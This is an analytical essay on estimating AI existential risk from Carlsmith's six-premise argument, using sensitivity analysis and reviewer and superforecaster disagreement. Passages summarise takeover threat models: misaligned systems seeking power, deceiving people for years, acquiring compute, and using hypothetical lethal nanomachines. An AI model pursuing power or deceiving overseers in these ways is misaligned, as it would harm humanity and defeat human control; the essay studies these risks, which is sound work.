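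The critics are right about the probability of catastrophe. Sandberg and colleagues use an arithmetic mean themselves. Each of their simulated galaxies has some chance of being empty, and their overall probability is close to the average of those chances. Averaging the simulated AI risks in the same way gives 9.65%.

Uncertainty can still lower the risk if the same unknown probability applies many times. Suppose people build 100 AI systems, and each independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.4%. But if the chance is the same for every system and equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%, the overall risk is only about 55%. This resembles the Fermi case, in which the same uncertain factors apply to billions of stars. Carlsmith's argument estimates the probability of a single outcome, so it contains no such repetition.

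### Whether the distribution matters more than the average

Froolow replied that the choice of average was a side issue because the distribution mattered more than any summary of it. In one of Froolow's examples, a homeowner hears that her house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells her that houses wired by a man called Smith have a 50% chance, while the others have a 1% chance. If Smith wired her house, she should replace the wiring or sell, and if not, she needs to do very little. No house has a 10% risk, so a plan based on that figure may suit nobody.

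This part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't support the 1.6%. Until the homeowner finds out who wired her house, a fair price for fire insurance still depends on the 10% average. The example also works only because Smith either wired the house or didn't, and the homeowner can find out which.

Froolow's simulated worlds have no such clear basis. One respondent might answer 50% because she thinks alignment is either almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. Another might answer 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on luck that no research could predict. The simulation treats the two answers as identical, although only the first respondent believes there are separate safe and dangerous worlds. The distribution shows how much the respondents disagree. To use it as a guide to possible worlds, an analyst would have to say which facts make one world safer than another.

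### How much each premise contributes to the spread

An analyst who has chosen a distribution for every premise can also work out which premises cause the most uncertainty in the result. Sobol indices measure this as shares of the result's variance, which is its average squared distance from its mean.

The first-order index of a premise is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned only that premise's value. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if she learned the value of every other premise. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) explains that, for independent inputs, the total index minus the first-order index is the share due to the premise's interactions with the others.

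In a model with only two premises, alignment difficulty is either 10% or 70% and timelines either 40% or 90%, as before. The four products are 4%, 9%, 28% and 63%, with a mean of 26% and a variance of 0.0537. If the analyst learns only the value for alignment difficulty, her estimate becomes either 6.5% or 45.5%, with a variance of 0.0380, or 71% of the total. If she learns only the value for timelines, her estimate becomes either 16% or 36%, with a variance of 0.0100, or 19% of the total. The remaining 10% comes from the interaction between the two premises. Adding it to each first-order index gives total indices of 81% for alignment difficulty and 29% for timelines.

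For any chain of independent premises, the indices depend only on each premise's coefficient of variation, cᵢ, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. The formulas are

first-order index = cᵢ² / (Π(1 + cⱼ²) − 1)

total index = cᵢ² × Πⱼ≠ᵢ(1 + cⱼ²) / (Π(1 + cⱼ²) − 1)

where Π multiplies over all the premises, and Πⱼ≠ᵢ over all except premise i. The denominator is the variance of the whole product divided by the square of its mean. The numerator of the first-order index is the variance that premise i would cause by itself, on the same scale.

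Applied to the earlier ranges for all six premises, the formulas give:

| Premise | Coefficient of variation | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difficulty | 0.75 | 24% | 51% |
| Disempowerment | 0.75 | 24% | 51% |
| Timelines | 0.38 | 6% | 18% |
| High-impact failures | 0.38 | 6% | 18% |
| Incentives | 0.19 | 2% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The first-order indices add up to about 62%, and interactions account for the other 38%. The total indices add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every premise involved in it.

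In a chain, these indices rank the premises by their coefficients of variation, much as a tornado diagram ranks them by the width of each range relative to its best guess. The gaps between the indices are larger because the coefficients are squared. Alignment difficulty has about twice the coefficient of variation of timelines and almost four times its first-order index. The indices also show how much of the uncertainty could not be removed by settling any single premise.

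Interactions can account for all of the variance. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) gives an example in which two independent inputs are multiplied and each has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1. This happens only if both inputs average zero, because the expected product is then zero whatever value either input takes. Uncertain probabilities always average above zero, so every uncertain premise in a chain has some effect of its own.

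The results also depend on whether risk is measured directly or on a logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which has no interactions. With the same ranges, alignment difficulty and disempowerment each account for about 42% of the variance in the logarithm of the risk, and timelines for 7%. The variance of the risk itself depends mostly on the few combinations with a high risk, while the variance of the logarithm also reflects differences between very small risks.

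*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses another measure, Borgonovo's delta, to find that all four factors contribute similarly to the uncertainty. Delta compares the whole distribution of the risk with the distribution after the analyst learns the value of one factor. No single factor was enough to explain the uncertainty, but that could also be true if the factors contributed unequally. In the two-premise example, one premise causes 71% of the variance and leaves the rest unexplained.

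### Sobol indices for an intelligence explosion

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies these methods to a model that isn't a simple chain. Tadepalli asks whether AI systems that do AI research could keep AI progress accelerating without more computing power or human researchers. In the model, this requires two rates of return to exceed 1. One depends on how fast AI systems become more efficient at the research tasks they can already do, and the other on how fast they become able to do new ones.

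Tadepalli drew six uncertain inputs 200,000 times. The efficiency condition held in 56% of the draws, the capability condition in 85% and both in 49%. If the two conditions were independent, both would hold in about 48%. The actual figure is slightly higher because both rates of return are divided by the growth of research effort, so a low value for that input raises both.

The rate of efficiency progress had a first-order index of 45%, and the growth of research effort had 11%. None of the other four inputs had an index above 2%. Learning the five inputs other than efficiency progress would remove 24% of the variance. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs.

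With so many draws, random error in the 49% is only about 0.1 percentage points. But Tadepalli warns that the 49% is a share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The indices also depend on the chosen distributions, and would change if the range for efficiency progress were narrower.

### What goes wrong when inputs are correlated

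Tadepalli drew the inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources. Separate sources make it less likely that the measurements share an error, but the quantities themselves could still be related. If they are, Sobol indices become hard to interpret. According to *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), the first-order effects can then sum to more than the total variance, and the total effects can sum to less than it.

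If two premises are always either both 10% or both 90%, learning one reveals the other, so each has a first-order index of 100% and the two indices add up to 200%. But once the analyst knows one premise, the other adds no uncertainty, so both total indices are zero. An analyst who saw only one kind of index could conclude either that each premise explained everything or that neither mattered.

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) examines an alternative that avoids these impossible sums. To calculate an input's Shapley effect, an analyst imagines learning the inputs one at a time, records how much that input reduces the variance, and averages the reduction over every possible order. The effects always add up to 100%, and the two linked premises receive 50% each.

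Shapley effects divide variance fairly between correlated premises, but they can't show which premise is responsible for the correlation. If uncertainty about how controllable AI systems are affects both alignment difficulty and disempowerment, Shapley effects will split the resulting variance between the two. To measure how much of it comes from this common cause, the analyst has to add controllability to the model as a separate input.

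## Which premises explain disagreement between experts

Sobol indices and Shapley effects divide one analyst's uncertainty among the premises. A similar calculation can divide up the disagreement between people, and Carlsmith's argument is unusual in having real answers from several reviewers. Their overall probabilities range from 0.00002% to more than 77%. They differ most over disempowerment and alignment difficulty, but this ranking changes considerably depending on which reviewers are included. About half of the spread arises because some reviewers are more worried than others about several premises at once.

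### Turning a ratio into a sum

Suppose one person's answers to the six premises are a₁ to a₆, with product A, and another person's are b₁ to b₆, with product B. The ratio A/B is the product of the six separate ratios, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

log(A/B) = log(a₁/b₁) + log(a₂/b₂) + ... + log(a₆/b₆)

Dividing each term by the total gives each premise's share of the disagreement. A share is negative if the person with the lower overall estimate gave the higher answer to that premise. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the shares.

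The number of percentage points a premise explains depends on the order in which the premises are changed. If Carlsmith replaced his 40% for disempowerment with the superforecasters' 5%, his estimate would fall by 4.5 points, from 5.1% to 0.6%. If he had already adopted their other five answers, the same replacement would lower it by only 1.5 points. On the log scale, the change is the same in either order.

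### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

In September 2022, the forecasting company Good Judgment collected answers from 21 superforecasters, each working alone. According to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, they then debated the questions as a team, other superforecasters joined in, and everyone could revise their answers in May 2023. The medians below come from that last round. Neither Carlsmith nor Good Judgment published the ratios or shares, which are calculated here from their numbers.

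| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio | Natural log of ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −0.21 | −6% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −0.12 | −4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −0.37 | −12% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 0.96 | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 8.0 | 2.08 | 65% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 0.86 | 27% |
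| Product | 5.1% | 0.21% | 24.6 | 3.20 | 100% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their answers to those three, combined with his answers to the rest, would give 10.3%, twice his own estimate. They thought it likely that people will build such systems and find them hard to align, but very unlikely that humanity will permanently lose power as a result.

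The gap was smaller when the superforecasters worked alone. Their medians were 13.5% for disempowerment and 76.5% for catastrophe, and the product of all six medians was about a sixth of Carlsmith's. Disempowerment already accounted for the largest share of the gap, at 62%. Because other forecasters joined before the final round, the figures don't show whether the debate changed people's minds or the newcomers were more sceptical.

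A set of medians also doesn't represent any one person's opinion, so the 25-fold gap is between one person's estimate and a composite. The 21 original answers on disempowerment ranged from 0% to 70%, and the group's median for the whole argument in May 2023 was 1%, compared with 0.2% for the composite.

Carlsmith did not move his estimates far towards those of the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their forecasting record as a guide to such long-range questions. He had already allowed for many thoughtful people putting the risk lower than he does, though the exercise made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view. He saw less reason to defer on the catastrophe premise because he considers it largely a question of ethics, where a good forecasting record is weaker evidence of good judgement.

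### The reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy also chose whom to ask for reviews, so the reviewers are not a random sample of experts. Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published the reviews of those who agreed and later added two more. One economist declined to make a review public. Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise, so with Carlsmith's own numbers there are ten complete sets of estimates.

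| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 43.5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30.0% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11.4% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9.0% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% |
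| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Three other reviewers' answers don't fit the table. Nate Soares answered a shorter version with three premises, David Wallace gave no number for catastrophe, and an anonymous computer scientist mostly gave upper or lower bounds.

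With more than two people, covariance can replace the ratio. The share of premise i is

cov(log pᵢ, log P) / var(log P)

where P is each reviewer's product. A premise has a large share if its answers vary a lot and tend to be high when the total is high. The shares add up to 100% because the logarithms of the six answers add up to the logarithm of the product. These figures, too, are new arithmetic, using natural logarithms and giving every reviewer equal weight.

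| Premise | Share without Thorstad | Share with Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 25% | 36% |
| Alignment difficulty | 25% | 47% |
| Timelines | 20% | 1% |
| High-impact failures | 17% | 6% |
| Catastrophe | 11% | 0.2% |
| Incentives | 2% | 9% |

### How one very low answer can set the ranking

Adding Thorstad to the other nine nearly doubles the share of the variance due to alignment difficulty and almost eliminates the share due to timelines. A probability can't exceed 100%, so an estimate of alignment difficulty can be at most 2.5 times Carlsmith's 40%, but Thorstad's 0.1% is 400 times lower. Variance is calculated from squared distances between logarithms, which gives such a low estimate even more weight. The logarithm of Thorstad's product is 12.3 units below the average of the other nine, all of which are within 2.5 units of that average.

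The timelines premise loses its share of the disagreement because Thorstad answered 75%, higher than most of the others, but had by far the lowest total. Among the other nine, high answers on timelines tend to go with high totals, and Thorstad's answers cancel that tendency.

Very small differences in such an answer can also change the ranking. If Thorstad had put alignment difficulty at 1% instead of 0.1%, disempowerment would rank first with 42% and alignment difficulty second with 37%. Few people can tell a 1% belief from a 0.1% belief by introspection. Zero has no logarithm, so the superforecaster who gave 0% for disempowerment could not be included without changing that answer.

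On the log scale, the difference between Garfinkel's 0.4% and Thorstad's 0.00002% is also about twice as large as the difference between Kokotajlo's 43.5% and Garfinkel's 0.4%. For someone deciding how much attention AI risk deserves, the difference between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel probably matters more. This is a good reason to calculate the shares without Thorstad as well, though it is not evidence against Thorstad's arguments.

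Even among the other nine experts, leaving out one more can change the ranking considerably. Leaving out Garfinkel as well cuts alignment difficulty's share from 25% to 13% and moves it from joint first to fifth. Leaving out Aschenbrenner instead puts disempowerment third, behind alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. Incentives come last each time, with no more than 5%.

### Whether people could keep misaligned AI in check

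Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted Carlsmith's credences for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, but halved his 40% for disempowerment, mainly because of competition. Countries and large companies often have aims that conflict with everyone else's, and they keep one another in check. Misaligned AI systems would likewise face many other AI systems, including specialised programs for defending computer networks. Governments could cut off a dangerous system's computing power by stopping chip shipments or bombing data centres. Aschenbrenner also thinks societies tend to be too cautious about new technology, and cites the suspension of a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects.

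On this view, AI systems could take over only if one of them improved very suddenly or many of them deceived people for years. Aschenbrenner finds the second scenario implausible because the systems would all have to fail in a similar way, and rival armies would have to hand control to them.

In replies printed alongside the review, Carlsmith argues that competition among AI systems doesn't keep humans in power. Chimpanzees have no say in what happens to the world, even though humans constantly compete with one another. He also argues that many systems might fail together because, if nobody has worked out how to align them, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. A trained system might need only a small part of the world's computing power to be dangerous, and it could buy or steal more, or persuade people to provide it.

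Part of Aschenbrenner's case is weaker once the earlier premises are assumed. Using one AI system to fight another is a good defence only if the first follows instructions, and those premises include the difficulty of alignment. The specialised defensive programs are more promising because they need not be APS systems. Carlsmith grants that it would be very reassuring if planning and strategic awareness gave AI systems no competitive advantage, but he doubts that this is the case. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people could keep up using only the tools they can control.

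At the other end, Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gives 95% to a premise that covers everything from deployment to catastrophe. He expects high-quality thinking to be the only real obstacle to technologies that would let an AI system defeat everyone else, such as microscopic machines that spread unnoticed and kill all humans at once. He also expects abilities to arrive in jumps, because a 90% finished design for such a machine does not have 90% of the effect. Carlsmith replies that aeroplanes and word processors started out poor and improved gradually, and that takeover stories become harder to tell without such machines, engineered diseases or unlimited hacking. He still finds jumps plausible, since a somewhat larger AI model might think much better than its predecessor.

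Reviewers can also put the same optimism into different premises. Anonymous 1, a software engineer on an AI research team, expected warnings and corrections to prevent trillion-dollar failures, and so gave such a failure only a 10% chance, but gave disempowerment a 90% chance if one occurred. These answers are consistent, because a failure that large would show that the corrections hadn't worked. Aschenbrenner expected such failures to be fairly common but correctable, and gave 65% and 20%. The two premises multiply to 9% for Anonymous 1 and 13% for Aschenbrenner, so the reviewers nearly agree on how likely disempowerment is once alignment is hard, even though their answers to each premise differ widely.

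### Whether AI systems would seek power

Garfinkel's 15% for alignment difficulty is the lowest estimate apart from Thorstad's. Garfinkel and Thorstad both doubt the usual argument from instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with many different goals will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal.

Garfinkel (2021), also answering the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, is wary of describing AI systems as having "objectives" and thinks it may be easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Garfinkel also thinks networks of many separate AI systems may do much of the advanced work, more like a company than a giant brain. The danger would then depend on how people connect the parts, and keeping humans involved at key points would help more. Carlsmith agrees that a company such as Google is not much like one very powerful person, but he suspects that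 much of the useful thinking would still happen inside the individual parts, where the usual alignment problems could arise.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the most developed version of this doubt. Thorstad argues that even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. An AI system would have to care so little about human disempowerment that it would accept that outcome in order to gain power.

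Thorstad accepts that training can produce mistaken goals. One simple AI agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignored the chests. But the examples mostly involve very simple systems and show far less misalignment than required. Language models learn from text on nearly every subject and understand moral objections. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons.

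Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about swapping around the values an agent places on different outcomes. Most such rearrangements favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that this doesn't show how likely any of those rearrangements is. Someone who could help an old woman across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her, but a decent person does not become more likely to commit a crime because there are more crimes they could commit.

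These objections show that a strong conclusion needs more support than the claim that power is useful. They don't by themselves justify 0.1%, because a lack of proof that AI systems will seek power is not evidence that safe systems will be easy to build. GPT-4o's refusal shows that it can recognise a bad plan, but the refusal is weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act when given real control, and a deceptive system would also refuse. Thorstad's total also depends on premises other than alignment difficulty. Raising the estimate for alignment difficulty to Carlsmith's 40% would bring the total only to 0.009%, because Thorstad gives permanent disempowerment just 0.5%.

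### Whether losing power would be a catastrophe

Aschenbrenner gives the catastrophe premise 50% for two reasons. First, people would fight hard against an AI system with terrible goals, so one that succeeded in taking over would probably be only slightly misaligned. It might, for example, maximise economic output and neglect opera. Second, its values might even be better than ours, since evolution was also a crude process and still produced human morality.

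Carlsmith disagrees with both. He thinks that in most cases where the first five premises hold, people will have wanted to stop the takeover and failed, so the result might not be mild. He also doubts that a system trained to maximise clicks on a website would develop anything like human morality. He worries more that AI systems would pursue things with no value to us than that they would be evil. He accepts that someone pessimistic enough about humanity's own future would see less to lose from a takeover.

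Some of this disagreement is about where one premise ends and the next begins. Aschenbrenner mostly left mild takeovers out of the 20% for disempowerment, and says that including them would have lowered the figure for catastrophe. If the 50% for catastrophe still partly reflects mild takeovers, doubt about whether a takeover would be severe has lowered the total twice. Garfinkel also found "disempowerment" hard to define, and asked whether it would cover a world in which computer copies of human brains had taken over the economy. Carlsmith called a takeover through voluntary trade an edge case.

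Combining the two premises is safer when comparing people who may have drawn the line between them differently. Together they account for 92% of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters and 36% of the spread among the nine reviewers.

### Why the same people worry about several premises

Across the nine reviewers, the logarithm of the product of the six answers has a variance of 2.34. Half of that, 1.17, is the sum of the variances for the individual premises, also in logarithms. The other half comes from correlation, because reviewers who give high answers to some premises tend to give high answers to others.

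The pattern is strongest among timelines, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. The logarithms of the answers to any two of these premises have a correlation between 0.75 and 0.89. Answers about high-impact failures are slightly negatively correlated with answers about all three, but only because of Anonymous 1. Without that reviewer, the correlations are about 0.5. All these figures are rough because so few people gave estimates.

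A belief that affects several premises at once would produce this pattern. Aschenbrenner expects APS systems to come well after other very capable AI. He says this is an important reason for his optimism about alignment, because researchers would have more experience and better tools by then. Soares expects APS systems early, and told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if human-level AI arrived after 2070. Although the two are at opposite ends of the range, both think more time would help, and they disagree about how much time there will be.

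Agreement on timelines could therefore remove more disagreement than the timelines premise's 20% share suggests. If all nine reviewers granted that premise completely and changed nothing else, the variance would fall by 34%, because the premise's correlations with the others would disappear too. Progress in AI since 2021 has made answers of 25% or 30% on timelines hard to defend. But reviewers with long timelines might also have to revise their later answers, which partly assumed a long wait.

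A general outlook, such as trust in institutions or distrust of dramatic predictions, could also push all of a person's answers in the same direction. If so, no single discovery would resolve much of the disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), reports a finding consistent with this. Sceptical and worried forecasters were roughly 20 percentage points apart, and resolving one of the best short-term questions would probably narrow that gap by only about one point.

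Alternatively, the reviewers may not have fully assumed the earlier premises when they answered the later ones. If a reviewer thinks disempowerment is 40% likely in a world full of APS systems, but answers 20% because she doubts those systems will exist, her total is half of what her beliefs imply. This mistake would make the low totals too low.

The answers alone can't distinguish between these explanations, since each predicts that high answers occur together, but follow-up questions can help. Carlsmith's question to Soares about a later arrival date is a good model because it tests which other numbers change when one assumption does.

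### What correlation does to mixed answers

Mixing different people's answers lowered the average in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, and it also lowers the average for the nine reviewers. The mean of their products is 11.8%, but it falls to 7.5% when each answer is drawn independently from a random reviewer. Most of the 11.8% comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose answers are consistently high, and mixing combines their answers with those of other reviewers. It also halves the variance of the product's logarithm, from 2.34 to 1.17, which makes the reviewers seem to disagree less than they do.

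Multiplying the median answers to each premise can distort the result in the other direction. The reviewers' medians are 65%, 80%, 65%, 65%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.9%. The median of the reviewers' own products is 5.1%, about half that. Several reviewers gave a very low answer to just one or two premises, often different ones. How low those answers are affects the reviewers' products but not the median for each premise.

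## Testing the list of premises itself

The superforecasters and the reviewers disagreed about the numbers, but nearly all of them answered questions about the same six premises. If that list is wrong, varying the numbers won't show it, because tornado diagrams, simulations and importance measures all take the formula for combining the premises as given.

Suppose a catastrophe would be just as likely if people built APS systems out of curiosity rather than because of strong incentives. The incentives premise then doesn't belong in the chain, and Carlsmith's other five credences multiply to 6.4%. An analyst who keeps the premise and varies it from 60% to 95% gets results between 3.9% and 6.1%, so the correct figure lies outside her range. She can't detect the error from elasticities either, because every premise in the chain has the same elasticity, whether or not it is needed.

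A missing route is just as hard to see, because every simulated total leaves out its risk. If a route outside the list carries a 4% risk, setting any one of the six premises to zero reduces the modelled risk to zero, but the real risk is still 4%. To find errors like these, an analyst has to compare the model with something outside it, such as a direct estimate or a model with a different structure.

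### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to roughly 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of nomination at about 75%.

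Yudkowsky's main explanation is weak conditioning. The probability for a late stage should assume that Trump has passed all the earlier ones, and a Trump who has done that is probably a better candidate than he seemed at the start. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each stage 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that he is weak and passes each stage 40% of the time. His chance of passing the first stage is

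0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 50%

A candidate who has passed four stages is probably strong (86%), because weak candidates rarely get that far, and he has a 72% chance of passing the last two. Before the first stage, his chance of passing all six is 11%, seven times the chance of getting heads on six independent coin flips. Yudkowsky suspects that even people who know the rule don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

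People also avoid extreme probabilities. If a claim should get 90% and someone divides it into ten equally likely steps, each step should get about 99%. A forecaster who never goes above 95% will get at most about 60% for the whole claim. Warnings about overconfidence can make this worse. The market price in March 2016 implied about 90% for one of the remaining stages and 80% for the other, and both figures would have sounded rash a few months earlier.

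The last mistake is to ignore other ways of reaching the outcome. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry on the same argument, Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight in Silver's sixth stage.

The comparison with the markets is a little unfair to Silver. By March 2016 bettors knew how large Trump's victories were and which rivals remained, while a forecaster in 2015 had to average over narrow and easy wins. An event with a 2% chance also still happens one time in 50. But a jump from 25% to 75% is large, and weak conditioning plausibly explains much of it.

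Soares applies the criticism to AI in his comments on Carlsmith's report. If a forecaster tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, her answer tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps. Carlsmith's six credences have a geometric mean of 61%, not far above 50%. But he gives separate reasons for most of them, and his 95% for the catastrophe premise shows that he is willing to use high numbers.

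### Replies in defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky advises people never to reason in stages. That advice goes too far, because the chain rule is a theorem and the mistakes he describes come from applying it badly. One reader replied that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" doesn't separate the method from its misuse, so a critic can dismiss an estimate for having several stages without showing which of its probabilities is wrong. Another reader saw no particular evidence that the mistake is common, and worried more about people who are overconfident in oversimplified models. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters reasoned in stages all the time.

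A good criticism shows where a probability wasn't properly conditioned on the earlier stages succeeding. Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate, with about 30 stages, of the chance that cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later) will work. One reader calculated that Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance of successfully getting someone frozen and keeping them frozen. If that succeeded, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later failures less likely too. Kaufman would have had to adjust almost every later number for that possibility.

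Carlsmith replies to Soares that arguments differ in how many separate conditions they really contain. For example, nobody should estimate in one step the probability that someone wins the lottery and shortly afterwards is struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A claim such as "AI will destroy humanity by 2070" also contains several conditions, since somebody has to build the AI and everyone has to fail to stop it. Estimating the claim as a whole makes these conditions easier to overlook. Carlsmith thinks his own argument needs at least about three separate claims.

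He also suggests that if one underlying factor makes several premises likely to be true together, the analyst should make that factor a premise. In the candidate example, she would first estimate the probability that the candidate is strong, then calculate the strong and weak cases separately. The strong case contributes 10.6 percentage points to the 11% total and the weak case 0.3. For AI, the factors Carlsmith suggests include very fast improvement in AI capabilities and general incompetence in how civilisation responds, each of which could affect both high-impact failures and disempowerment.

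A long list of routes to doom can instead make an estimate too high. If a pessimist lists ten independent routes and gives each a probability of 10% when 2% would be right, her total probability of doom is about 65% instead of 18%. When people are reluctant to use extreme numbers, they lower estimates that multiply many conditions and raise estimates that combine many routes.

### Comparing a direct estimate with the product

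A simple test is to ask forecasters for the probability of the whole catastrophe as well as for each premise. If the forecasters are consistent, and both approaches cover the same scenarios, the direct estimate should equal the product of the premise probabilities.

| Forecaster | Direct estimate | Product of premises | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Froolow's survey respondents | 23.2% | 18.7% | 1.2 |
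| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.2% | about 5 |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | 44% | 1.5 |

The direct estimate is higher in all three cases, as we would expect from the multiple-stage fallacy. But people also tend to overrate vivid stories with many parts, which would produce the same kind of gap by raising the direct estimates. We therefore can't tell from a gap alone which number to change, only that something is inconsistent.

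Kokotajlo's direct estimate and premise-by-premise estimate differ widely if the timelines premise is taken as true. Kokotajlo gave that premise 77% and directly estimated the risk at 65%, which implies a risk of 84% if APS systems become possible. The other five answers multiply to 57%. Asking Kokotajlo a follow-up question about that case would show which figure Kokotajlo finds more convincing.

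The superforecasters may each be consistent despite the gap, because both figures are based on medians. Suppose three forecasters answer two premises. One says 20% and 100%, another says 100% and 20%, and the third says 20% and 20%. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives overall estimates of 20%, 20% and 4%, with a median of 20%. But the median for each premise is also 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. There is a fivefold gap for the group even though each forecaster is consistent. Froolow's averages can cause the same problem, so the test works best on one person at a time.

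A gap between the product of the premises and an overall estimate can also measure the risk that the premises leave out. Lifland's answers for the six premises multiply to 30%, but Lifland put the risk of any existential catastrophe caused by AI, whether or not the premises hold, at about 35–40%. The extra five to ten points are an estimate of the risk from routes outside the six premises, so the gap is not an error.

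Soares ran a version of the test on himself. On a version of Carlsmith's argument with three premises, he gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that six premises would give him a lower figure, and his quick answers of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiply to 69%. His answer on timelines stayed the same, while each of the other two premises fell from 95% to about 90% when divided, so the drop did not come from any single premise.

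Close agreement between a forecaster's direct estimate of the total risk and the estimate she builds from premises is weak evidence that her model is right. She may have chosen premises to match a total she already had in mind, and if she has overlooked a route to catastrophe, both estimates will probably leave it out.

### Survival as a conjunction

Carlsmith tried to counter one bias by restating his argument in positive terms, with six ways for things to turn out well. Soares replies that this changes nothing, because any one of the six is enough for safety. A forecaster who gives 50% to each will now get a 98% chance of survival, which is the same answer as before. Soares thinks the fairer comparison is with an argument in which survival needs several things to go right. He offers an example with numbers that are not his own:

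| Condition for survival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humanity has at least 20 years to prepare | 50% |
| The technical problem of alignment is fairly easy | 75% |
| Researchers take alignment seriously and work on it competently | 60% |
| All three | 22.5% |

The same modest uncertainty now gives a 77.5% risk. The direction of the error depends on which side of the argument has its probabilities multiplied, as it does with the median in a simulation.

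Lifland makes a related point by analogy with board games, where players often aim for a position from which they are very likely to win. The equivalent for AI would be a stable state in which nobody builds a system that takes power. A forecaster who imagines one dangerous system may forget how many developers there are. If ten independent developers each have a 90% chance of staying safe, the chance that they all do is only 35%. Carlsmith agrees that such a state matters but thinks a full account of winning would be too broad, because it would have to cover misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland answers that forecasters could still ask which states are stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe.

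Carlsmith's main objection to Soares's example is that humanity might survive without all three conditions. Alignment could turn out well on a short timeline, or a fairly incompetent research community could solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity always survives when the conditions hold, and survives with probability s when they don't, its total chance is

0.225 + 0.775 × s

Soares's calculation sets s, the chance that people survive even when something goes wrong, to zero. If s is 50%, the overall chance of survival is 61%. Reaching Carlsmith's 95% requires an s of about 94%, so the argument is about how large s is.

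Carlsmith gives some reasons to expect that they often can. Developers test systems in limited settings, learn what goes wrong and take away access when they see problems, rather than putting AI in charge of the world all at once. He also expects a serious accident to change people's behaviour. If an AI system crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, he can imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. One place he would look for evidence is much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island.

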